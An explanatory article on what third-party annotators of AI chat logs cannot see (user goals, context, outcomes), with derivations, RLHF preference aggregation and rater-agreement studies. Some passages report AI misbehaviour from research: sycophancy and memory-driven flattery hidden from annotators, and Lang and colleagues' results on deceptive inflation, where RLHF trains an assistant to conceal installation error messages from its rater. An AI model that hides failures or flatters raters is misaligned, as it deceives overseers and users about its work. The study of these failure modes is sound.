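# What log annotators cannot observe: user goals, context and downstream outcomes

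## What a conversation log shows and what it leaves out

A conversation log is the stored text of a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, sometimes with records of the tools the assistant used. Companies and researchers collect many logs and want to know whether the assistant helped. Often, instead of asking the user, they give the log to a *log annotator*, a person or language model that took no part in the conversation, and treat the annotator's judgment as the conversation's label. A *participant rater* is a user who rates their own conversation.

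An annotator can read what the user and the assistant typed. Whether the assistant helped also depends on why the user asked, what situation the user was in, and what the user did next. The log usually doesn't record these things.

### What a log contains

Public collections give a fair idea of what conversation logs contain. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a demonstration site where visitors could try different models. According to *RAW* (2026), a paper on how deployed models refuse requests, each record has a conversation identifier, the model's name, the text, the number of turns, the language, automatic moderation scores and a redaction flag. It has no timestamps or user identifier. WildChat, which came from a free chatbot, adds a timestamp, the exact model version, the sampling settings and a scrambled form of the user's IP address, which researchers can use to group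 conversations that probably came from the same person.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public by link. The additional details it keeps vary by product: source citations for Perplexity and Grok, the model's visible reasoning for Grok and Claude, and the time of each turn for ChatGPT and Grok. The researchers also used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifying details from the text. Privacy requires this kind of cleaning, but it can also remove some of the little information a log contains about the user.

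Nearly all of the extra detail concerns the assistant or the mechanics of the exchange. None of the three collections has a field for the user's purpose or the outcome of the conversation. An annotator learns those things only if the user mentioned them.

### Who annotates, and what the labels are for

Many annotators are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers read dialogues in which one person recommends films to another. The workers were asked to take the perspective of the person looking for a film and rate 18 qualities, such as satisfaction, usefulness and rapport. Other projects use experts, and the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes how their ratings can stand in for those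 of users. AI companies also hire contractors and train them for the work.

An *LLM judge* is a language model used as a log annotator. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests the two common formats. A pointwise judge scores one conversation, here from 0 to 10, and a pairwise judge picks the more successful of two. Under a baseline prompt in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), the judge must predict the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5 using only the current task, the conversation so far and the reply, and may not use a user profile.

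One main use of the labels is to measure how well a product is doing. Yan and colleagues had a language model list the user's intentions in each conversation, mark each one as completely, partially or not fulfilled, and combine the marks into a score. The model could not list an intention that left no trace in the text. Labels are also used to compare models. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each model's replies on four qualities, and the averages gave an overall comparison.

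The remaining use is training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce outputs that raters score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and a model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score a rater would give. The reward model outputs a number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y, and is trained so that σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) estimates the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability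 approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. In the last step, the first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

No person rates anything in that last step, so the raters' blind spots affect every later answer through the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure captures mostly the preferences of their labelers and researchers.

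### Four things a label can stand for

"Did the assistant help?" is an ambiguous question, and annotation projects do not all mean the same thing by it.

A label may stand for *satisfaction*, meaning how good the user felt the conversation was, as the user reports it or an annotator guesses it. PARADISE, a 1997 framework that the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* calls the best known for task-oriented systems, computes a satisfaction score from a questionnaire and fits a linear regression to predict that score from features of the dialogue. A label may instead stand for *task success*, meaning whether the task was completed, checked against something other than opinion. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for users, measures satisfaction and task success as separate targets.

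Two further targets concern what happens after the conversation ends. The *downstream outcome* is what happens because of the conversation, including the user's decisions and their results. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The user's *longer-term welfare* is broader. It is how well their life goes over months and years, and a user can get exactly the result they wanted and still be worse off.

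Suppose a user asks for a ten-week marathon plan with no more than four runs a week. The user is delighted with the plan, which is clear and encouraging but breaks the limit by including five runs in week six. The user skips one of them without much thought and finishes the race. The training also wears down a bad knee, and a year later the user cannot run. The user was satisfied and got the outcome they hoped for, but the plan failed the task as stated and the user's welfare suffered. Two annotators who disagree about this conversation may be answering different questions. A careful annotator could count the runs in week six, perhaps more accurately than the user did, but could not learn about the race or the knee from the log.

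### Goal, context and outcome

Suppose two users send an assistant identical messages, saying that they want to leave their job and asking for a letter to their manager. The assistant writes each of them a short, courteous resignation letter, and each replies "thanks, perfect". One user had already decided to resign and wanted help with the wording. The other was still undecided and had no savings, but resigned the next day.

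The two logs are identical, and both lack three kinds of information. One is the *user goal*, what the user wanted from the conversation, whether or not they said so. The decided user wanted a letter, while the undecided user was still working out whether to go, and a letter was at most part of what they wanted. Another is *context*, facts about the user that affect whether an answer helps, such as prior knowledge, circumstances and constraints. A question about savings would have slightly annoyed someone who had already decided, but it might have been the most useful line in the conversation for someone with no savings. The last is the *downstream outcome*, in this case a resignation that the undecided user might not otherwise have made.

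Since the logs are identical, an annotator has no grounds for labelling them differently. The best an annotator can do is give a *calibrated label*, which equals the average true benefit over all users who could have produced the same log and can therefore be wrong about both of these users.

Both users knew their goal and circumstances during the conversation and could have typed them, but the outcome did not exist yet. A participant rater who gives an *immediate rating*, at the end of the conversation and before its outcome is known, therefore knows the goal and the context but not the outcome, and the undecided user may have meant "perfect" sincerely. A *hindsight rating* comes after the rater has seen an outcome, real or simulated. To learn the real outcome, someone has to do a *follow-up*, contacting the user days or weeks later to ask what they did and how it turned out.

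These limits also apply to search engines. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, includes the type of need, the context of the query and the eventual use of the information among the factors that determine whether a search succeeds. Eventual use was also a problem for Ouyang and colleagues, who at first asked labelers to mark outputs as potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Their labelers instead judged narrower things visible in the output, such as whether it contained violent content.

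### The assumption behind log annotation

Log annotation assumes that an outsider can tell whether a conversation served the user. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) states this as a hypothesis about satisfaction and adds that nobody had sufficiently verified it. Four years later, Müller and colleagues still call it largely untested for conversations in which a system makes recommendations. Researchers can test it by comparing annotators' labels with the users' own.

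Chu and colleagues trace the practice to the Cranfield paradigm, the standard method for evaluating search engines. It is named after experiments that Cyril Cleverdon led at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. A Cranfield test has a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of search topics and a list of judgments recording which documents are relevant to which topic. Researchers can then score any number of search systems on the same topics without involving users.

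In the experiment that set the pattern, though, the people who supplied the questions also judged relevance. As Sanderson recounts, Cleverdon took about 200 recent research papers and asked each one's authors for a question that summed up the problem behind it. The authors then rated the papers they had cited, on a scale of 1 to 5, for relevance to their own question. Cleverdon's students searched the whole collection of 1,400 documents for anything missed, and the authors decided whether it counted. Researchers later gave this up. Lecture notes by Hagen, Potthast and Stein (2023) describe judgment by the users who supplied the topics as the ideal, and judgment by third parties as what happens in practice.

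Search evaluation could make up for the loss with a written description of what the user needed. TREC, a series of evaluation conferences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 1992, modelled its main task on an analyst who searches on someone else's behalf and receives a full description of what that person needs. Each topic had a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative defining what would count as relevant. One title was "Impact of foreign textile imports on U.S. textile industry". According to its narrative, the impact could be positive or negative and could include changes in markets, manufacturing volume or business methods. A log annotator gets no such narrative, and the user's messages are closer to the title.

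The judges also had an easier question to answer. According to Voorhees in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, the Cranfield tradition reduces relevance to similarity of topic, which a reader can assess from a document and a well-described topic. Sanderson reports that Cooper, one of the early critics, argued that usefulness is what matters and that a document can be on topic yet of no use to the person searching. Voorhees (2019) replies in *The Evolution of Cranfield* that the method succeeded largely because of its limits, since ranking documents is close enough to what users do to be informative and abstract enough to be inexpensive and widely applicable. This is a good defence of relevance judgments, but it applies poorly to a label meant to record whether a conversation helped, because that label depends on the usefulness that the older method set aside.

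People who run annotation projects know about this problem. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to try to infer what the user intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They also acknowledge that a labeler may infer a different intention from the one the user had. Skipping unclear prompts helps only when labelers can tell that something is missing, and they can't tell from the request for a resignation letter because it looks clear.

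### Why use outsiders anyway

Evaluators usually rate logged conversations instead of studying real users because of cost. Müller and colleagues note that interactive studies with real users are expensive and hard to scale, whereas they paid crowd workers £3.75 to rate ten dialogues, which typically took 23 minutes. LLM judges make much larger numbers practical, and the customer-service comparison used 6,000 test cases for every model. But annotation can cost more than collecting feedback from existing users. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, while a company with a popular product can gather clicks and thumbs-up ratings for very little. Kim, Yilmaz and Thomas (2017), in *Offline Evaluation for Information Retrieval*, make the same point about search engines, but add that these signals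 are noisy and require a running system with many users, which a model still in development does not have.

Annotators are also easier to hold to one standard than users, who each have their own idea of what deserves a 4 out of 5 and usually rate only their own conversations. Annotators can rate conversations from every competing system under the same instructions. Voorhees (2002) argues in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that this kind of control makes search experiments more sensitive and cheaper than tests with users.

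People often ask about a drug interaction or a tax rule because they do not know the answer, so they are poorly equipped to notice a wrong one. A pharmacist or an accountant reading the log may spot the error at once, but Kim and colleagues list medicine and engineering among the fields where capable judges can be scarce.

For training, the most important reason to use an outside rater is their distance from the assistant. An assistant can raise its rating by flattering or persuading the rater, and *manipulation resistance* here means how little it can gain that way instead of by helping. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and changed how it uses feedback. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy, the tendency of models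 to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Separating the two roles is harder in a conversation of several turns, which has to continue in real time and cannot wait for someone else to rate each reply. It also protects only partly against manipulation, because the outside rater, though not the target of the flattery, still reads it.

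## When missing information makes a label wrong

A calibrated label can be wrong about both users who asked for a resignation letter and still be useful, because a company training an assistant wants replies that work out well across many users. For that purpose, a label that is right on average can be as good as knowing how the reply worked out for each user.

### Why calibrated labels can be enough for training

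Let t be the log, h the parts of the user's goal and context that the log leaves out, and U the true benefit of the conversation to the user, including what happens afterwards. The calibrated label is g(t) = E[U | t], the average of U given the log.

Now assume that the assistant knows nothing about h beyond what is in the log. Its replies depend only on the conversation so far, while the user's messages depend on the conversation and on h. The probability of meeting a user with hidden facts h and ending up with log t is then a product of three parts:

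P(h, t) = P(h) × P(user's messages | h, conversation so far) × P(assistant's replies | conversation so far)

To find P(h | t), the share of users behind this log who have hidden facts h, divide the product by its sum over every possible h. The assistant's part does not contain h, so the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels. Two assistants may produce a given log at very different rates, but the mix of users behind it is the same for both. One function g therefore works for every assistant, and averaging it over the logs an assistant produces gives the average benefit to that assistant's users:

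E[g(t)] = E[E[U | t]] = E[U]

An assistant that maximizes its average calibrated label also maximizes average benefit, so the annotator not knowing h doesn't make training worse on average. The labels are also less noisy than perfect reports of each user's benefit would be, because they leave out the random variation in which user turned up.

Suppose that 70% of the users who ask for a resignation letter in the same words have already decided and gain 1 from the letter, while 30% are undecided and lose 1. The calibrated label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Now suppose the assistant first asks whether the user is sure and has savings. The question annoys decided users, which reduces their gain to 0.9, and leads undecided users to put off resigning, which leaves them at 0. The annotator can now tell the two groups apart by their answers and labels their logs 0.9 and 0, so the average label rises to 0.7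 × 0.9 = 0.63. Training on the labels therefore rewards the assistant for finding out which users are undecided, even though the annotator did not know this in the original logs.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related result. A rater who sees only part of what happened still gives an assistant the right score on average if the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly about probabilities. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic. In the derivation above, the rater does not need to know how the assistant behaves, because the assistant has no private information to act on.

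It relies on four other conditions. The label must be used to judge averages, not single conversations. Annotators must guess the mix of users correctly, and the assistant must not know more about the user than they do. Annotators must also say how much each answer benefits the user, not just which of two answers is better.

### Judging a single conversation

In the letter example, a label of 0.4 is 0.6 too low for a decided user and 1.4 too high for an undecided one. The average squared error is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.84, which is the variance of true benefit among users with this log.

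Real annotators also differ from one another. If their labels vary around 0.4 with a variance of 0.5, a single annotator has an expected squared error of 1.34, of which 0.84 comes from differences between users that no annotator can see and 0.5 from noise. Averaging ten independent annotators cuts the noise to 0.05 and the total to 0.89, but adding more annotators can't bring the total below 0.84. Close agreement around 0.4 therefore shows only that the annotators read the log the same way.

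Over many conversations, the differences between users average out. For 1,000 conversations with this log, the average true benefit will typically fall within about 0.03 of 0.4. That is accurate enough for a company comparing two versions of its assistant. But someone investigating a complaint, or looking for users whom the assistant harmed, needs to know about particular people, and everyone with this log gets the same label. How much this matters depends on the log. Most people who ask for the French word for "spoon" want much the same thing, so the benefit varies little between them.

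### Guessing the mix of users wrongly

Suppose annotators believe that 90% of the users who make the letter request had already decided, when the true figure is 70%. They give the immediate letter a label of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Asking first still gets an average label of 0.63, because the users' answers show which group they belong to. Training on these labels favours the immediate letter, although its true benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.63 for asking first. Hiring more annotators does not help if they all share the mistaken belief.

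*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) finds many underspecified queries in existing evaluation datasets. Without context, evaluators have to make assumptions about who is asking, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong label. The paper reports that supplying context as follow-up questions and answers can change an evaluation's conclusions.

One remedy is to correct cheap labels using a small number of better ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses an LLM judge to score every answer and collects a costly, trusted label for a small sample. It then fits a curve that converts judge scores into expected trusted labels. For each new assistant, it checks on another small sample whether the curve's errors still average zero. The paper tests this method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The curve passed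 this check for a near-copy of the original assistant, a premium model and a version with a reworked prompt, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful assistant by 0.31.

That failure is consistent with the derivation, in which one function g works for every assistant, because g takes the whole log as input and a judge's score only summarizes it. Many different logs can earn the same score, and assistants differ in which of those logs they tend to produce. Training makes this worse by steering an assistant toward the logs that annotators overrate. The trusted labels in this experiment also came from a language model, GPT-5, so the results support the statistical method but don't show that the corrected labels match what happened to users. Testing that would require outcome data, for instance from follow-up.

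### When the assistant knows more than the annotator

Many assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations or look things up with tools. Suppose the assistant's memory from last week records whether the user has decided to resign, but the annotator's log doesn't include that memory. Suppose also that the annotator's labels are the same calibrated ones as before.

| What the assistant does | Average true benefit | Average label |
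|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter at once for everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Asks everyone first | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Uses its memory to ask only undecided users | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The assistant that uses its memory helps users most but gets the lowest label. It writes immediate letters only for decided users, who gain 1 each, but the annotator still assumes the old mix of users and labels each letter 0.4. In the derivation, the assistant's part of the product now depends on h, so it no longer cancels. An annotator who knew how this assistant behaves would label its immediate letters 1, as in the result Lang and colleagues prove, but the assistant's behaviour keeps changing during training.

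Training on these labels would teach the assistant to question everyone, including people whose answers it already knows. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means giving up real performance to look good to the rater. They also define *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant makes its performance look better than it is. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any suboptimal behaviour that RLHF settles on must show at least one of these two problems.

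The main example is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The assistant can hide error messages, so a rater who sees none cannot tell whether the CUDA installation failed or was never attempted. When the installation had a 50% chance of success and the rater thought concealment 50% likely on seeing no message, standard RLHF trained the assistant to hide the errors, and so did a modified version that accounted for what the rater could not see. When the chance of success was 10% and the rater thought concealment 90% likely, standard RLHF trained the assistant to attempt the installation and leave any errors visible, although skipping it would have been better. The modified version trained it to skip the installation. These are toy models with a handful of states, but they show that a suspicious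 rater does not solve the problem and can lead the assistant to attempt installations it should skip.

Statisticians met the same difficulty in medicine when they used past records to estimate how a new treatment rule would perform. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *sequential ignorability* for the assumption that past decisions depended on nothing relevant outside the record. Doctors often break this assumption by reacting to how a patient looks or to something the patient mentions, without recording it. The paper shows that when unrecorded facts affect every decision, even a small influence on each can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is worrying for long tasks in which an assistant acts on dozens of tool results that annotators never see.

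An assistant's memory can also hide flattery from annotators. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, points out that a memory system can retrieve a belief the user expressed in an earlier conversation, which can then influence a later answer. An annotator who reads only the later conversation sees a confident answer and has no reason to suspect that the assistant is agreeing with the user. Giving annotators the same memory and tool results that the assistant had would remove this gap, but it would reduce users' privacy and give annotators more to read.

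### Comparisons instead of amounts

The derivation assumes that annotators report how much a conversation helped, but in RLHF they usually compare answers. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If every user picks the answer they value more, A wins 60 to 40. Yet the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 for B. The votes do not show that A's supporters value B almost as much.

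If log annotators each picture only the most likely user, they will all choose A. They can avoid this error by weighing all the possible users, since B is then clearly better.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. In its opening example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This change helps most users slightly but deprives a few of information they need to pay for college.

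They prove that a reward model trained on such comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This is an answer's average probability of winning against every answer in the set, with its comparison against itself counted as one half. With two answers, the ranking matches the majority vote. With three or more, it can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In one of their examples, 60% of users value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Answer a has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and beats each of them by 60 to 40. But b beats c by 90 to 10, so b has a Borda count of 0.60 and ranks above a, which has 0.57.

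In general, no algorithm can tell from comparisons alone which answer users value more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations in which everyone values answer a at 0. In one, half the users value answer b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, the values are 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Half of each population prefers b, so the comparisons are identical, even though b is better on average in the first population and a is better in the second. Comparisons do give the right ranking, apart from some unusual cases, when users' values scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. If the data instead record how much each user values an answer, ordinary regression always recovers the average.

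*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. That would rule out the three-answer reversal, but not the first example, where the majority picks the worse answer.

People's choices are not perfectly consistent, which can help. Suppose a user picks A over B with probability σ(5d), where d is the difference in value to that user and σ is the logistic function. In the 60–40 example, A's supporters choose A only 62% of the time because they barely care, while B's supporters choose B 99% of the time. B wins overall by 62 to 38, which is the right result. If the coefficient is raised from 5 to above about 16, choices become nearly consistent and A wins again.

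*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows how far this kind of noise can be relied on. When there are many possible answers and each user makes one comparison, with the same factor of 5 and values between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average benefit, even with unlimited users. In the worst case, a small minority care a great deal about one answer and the majority care very little about any of them. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the cause as RLHF giving less weight to users who strongly favour one of the two outputs. This happens because a user can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, however much it matters to them.

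Asking the same user several times would reveal more. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the number of repeated comparisons needed for each user and task grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between the models. But the proof treats each repetition as an independent choice, and a person who remembers their last answer will probably repeat it. Existing data also has few votes per user. Aiyer and Shao note that a 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

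The more direct solution is to ask labelers how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and gathered over 25,000 such judgments. The labelers said this took only 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone.

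Money is a less natural unit for adding up benefits to different users. A low-income student may be able to pay very little for information about the Pell Grant, however valuable it is to them. Whitfill and Slocum make labelers comparable by dividing each one's amounts by their standard deviation, but this also removes any real difference in how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise a more basic concern about averages, that giving full weight to the users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

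## Comparing annotators' labels with the users' own

Researchers measure how often log annotators are wrong by comparing users' ratings of their own conversations with outsiders' ratings of the same logs. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), participants answered a questionnaire after each dialogue. Three outsiders then answered the same questions about that dialogue, with instructions to respond as if they were the user.

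### Measuring agreement

Suppose a user grades five conversations 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and an annotator grades them 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Exact agreement*, the share of conversations with identical grades, is zero, and the *mean distance* between the grades is one point. But agreement on *rank order* is perfect, because the annotator is always one grade stricter and so puts the conversations in the same order as the user. This strictness doesn't matter to a company comparing two versions of its assistant, provided the same annotator grades both, but it would mislead a company that wants to know what share of its users were satisfied.

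Raters also agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested agents that operate a web browser for simulated users. A language model and two human annotators decided whether the user had mentioned each requirement of the task, and one of the annotators agreed with the model 84.7% of the time. But the model answered yes for 82.6% of the requirements, so an annotator who always said yes would have done nearly as well. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

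κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Here it was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the measure to three or more raters, and weighted versions count near misses as partial agreement.

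### Reliability and validity

Many projects have no ratings from users and report how well the annotators agree with one another. Agreement measures *reliability*, whether another annotator would give the same label, but not *validity*, whether the label matches what it stands for, such as the user's satisfaction. Annotators who share a mistaken belief about users, as in the letter example, produce labels that are reliable but not valid.

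*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) checks two LLM judges, which choose the more satisfying of two dialogues, against crowd workers' ratings. Crowd workers agreed with the judges in 59% of ratings (kappa 0.34) but with each other in only 47% (kappa 0.19). The judges therefore matched crowd workers' choices at least as well as another crowd worker would have. But neither the judges nor the crowd workers were the users in these dialogues, so the comparison can't show whether the users would have made the same choices.

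Müller and colleagues studied reliability more closely, with 1,053 crowd ratings of 200 film recommendation dialogues, about five for each dialogue. They divided the variation in scores into real differences between dialogues, differences in how strict the raters were, and everything else. The reliability of an average over k raters is then

R = σ²_dialogue / (σ²_dialogue + (σ²_rater + σ²_other) / k)

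For a single rater, R ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, so at most 30% of the variation in one rater's scores came from the dialogue. Averaging about five raters raised R to between 0.41 and 0.69.

Low reliability limits validity. A score with reliability R can't correlate above √R with anything else, including the user's true satisfaction. For satisfaction ratings, that limit is about 0.55 with one worker and 0.83 with five. An estimated 21 workers would raise the reliability to 0.90, but even that score could differ from the user's true satisfaction. Müller and colleagues had no satisfaction ratings from the people in the dialogues, so their results concern reliability only.

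They also found that ratings for many of the 18 qualities were correlated. Dialogues rated highly for satisfaction were also rated highly for trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy. Ratings of accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and transparency also rose and fell together. Müller and colleagues call this a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of specific qualities. A worker who enjoys reading a dialogue may mark its recommendations as accurate without knowing whether they suited the person who asked. Ratings of rapport and humanness were more independent, but they were also the least reliable. It is also possible that these qualities go together for users in short conversations about films, but checking this would require the participants' own ratings.

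### Annotators who agree with each other but not with the user

Chu and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the two kinds of agreement can differ. Over 45 days in the winter of 2021–22, 51 people at a Chinese university brought their own questions to a conversational search service. Another 25 people played the assistant, looking up answers with search engines and replying to the users. This is known as the Wizard-of-Oz method, a common way to study systems that do not yet work well by having people play the system, secretly or openly.

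 The project produced 1,131 conversations. Afterwards, each user graded every reply and the conversation as a whole from 0 to 4.

Nine annotators, in groups of three, then read the logs and graded them from the user's point of view. Where the three disagreed, the researchers asked each of them to look again. Next they showed each annotator the other two's original grades, and finally they brought the three together to talk until they reached a consensus. These are the results for grades of whole conversations:

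| Stage | Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | Exact agreement with the user | Agreement with the user after merging the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grades | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| After a second look | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| After seeing the others' grades | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |

After discussion, the annotators agreed with each other almost unanimously, but their labels were hardly any closer to the users' own. A senior annotator who read the three annotators' reasons and decided alone did slightly better than the discussion, matching the users' labels exactly 38% of the time. Merging the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", improved agreement with users much more than revising the labels did, so a large part of the disagreement was over which of those two grades to give.

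Discussion did not improve the annotators' rank order either. Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently and checked whether the annotators preferred the one the user had graded higher. The annotators did so for 71% of pairs both before and after discussion. When the researchers compared each annotator's preferences first and combined them afterwards, the figure fell from 77% before discussion to 72% after it.

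The percentages in the table seem to cover only the contested conversations that went through revision. When all three annotators independently gave the same grade, the user also gave it in 62% of conversations. When only two of the three agreed, the user matched them in 48%. These two groups make up more than 85% of all conversations, so exact agreement across the whole collection must be above 40%. With the top two grades merged, the user agreed with three unanimous annotators 91% of the time and with a majority of two 68% of the time. Agreement among annotators is therefore a useful sign that the user would agree only if they reached it independently rather than through discussion.

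The researchers also examined 33 conversations in which the user's and annotators' grades differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower grade in 29 of them. Eight of those users gave no reason. Of the other 21, eight said that the replies were too short to be useful and three that they were too long. Two users complained that replies were off the point, two that they were one-sided and two that they were slow. The remaining complaints were about an aggressive tone, outdated information, poor organization and the lack of a clarifying question. Whether a reply is too short depends on how much the user needed and already knew, which annotators have to guess. Annotators also don't experience the wait that two of the users complained about.

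Annotators can also be harsher than users. In the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build chatbots for the public to talk to, users rated their own conversations. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) reports low agreement between these ratings and an expert's, with a kappa of 0.13. The expert gave low ratings to 56% of the conversations, while the users gave them to 40%. Because the bias can go in either direction, a fixed correction taken from one project could make another project's labels worse.

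### People judging results for their own searches

Low agreement with users could also mean that users rate carelessly. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, avoided this problem by using comparisons in which one side was better than the other. They collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors submitted from their own Google search history. For each experiment, they assigned between 4,420 and 5,000 of these queries, each to its owner and five other assessors, and showed two sets of ten results side by side. Everyone had to pick the side they would prefer if they had issued the query, and the screen did not indicate to owners that a query was theirs.

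In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse. Owners favoured the better set more strongly than other assessors did in all five, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The table shows how many assessors of each kind the researchers would have needed to establish that one set was better.

| How the worse set differed from the better one | Owners needed | Others needed |
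|---|---|---|
| Below the same top result, Google's results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two results from places 2–5 changed places with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 moved up to fifth place in a list of results 1 and 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| The results came from the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

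The last row has the largest saving, 44%. Removing "Mastercard" from a query about a particular credit card's warranty gives results that still look sensible to a stranger, but the person who typed the word probably had a reason for it. In this experiment, the other assessors were more likely than owners both to choose the worse set and to see no difference.

Owners might have recognized results from their original search, which would have helped them in the experiments that used Google's usual top ten. But owners also did better in the experiment in the first row, where neither set resembled what they had seen. The differences were small, at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other assessors also preferred the better set in all five experiments, although in most of them it would have taken more assessors to establish this. This fits an earlier finding by Voorhees, which Chouldechova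 and Mease cite, that using judges who had not written the search topics made little difference to which search systems scored higher.

A sixth experiment, which tested a real change to Google's search algorithm, suggests that outsiders can sometimes get the overall answer wrong as well. The outsiders disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, which was closer to how people behaved when Google tried it on live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease could not publish the details, so readers cannot check this result.

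### Single replies and whole conversations

Annotators' ratings can be close to users' own when the request is simple. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked eight people to complete 30 set goals with Amazon's Alexa. The users rated each reply by itself for half of the goals, and rated the interaction so far after each turn for the rest. Annotators then rated the same turns in the same two ways.

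For single replies, the annotators' ratings correlated at 0.94 with each other and 0.76 with the users' ratings. For the interaction so far, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.36. To rate a reply to "play latest hits", an annotator mostly needs to know whether Alexa played them. Rating the interaction so far also means guessing how much an earlier failure still bothers the user. The annotators who rated single replies could also see what happened next, such as the user repeating a request, and Bodigutla and colleagues told them to take it into account.

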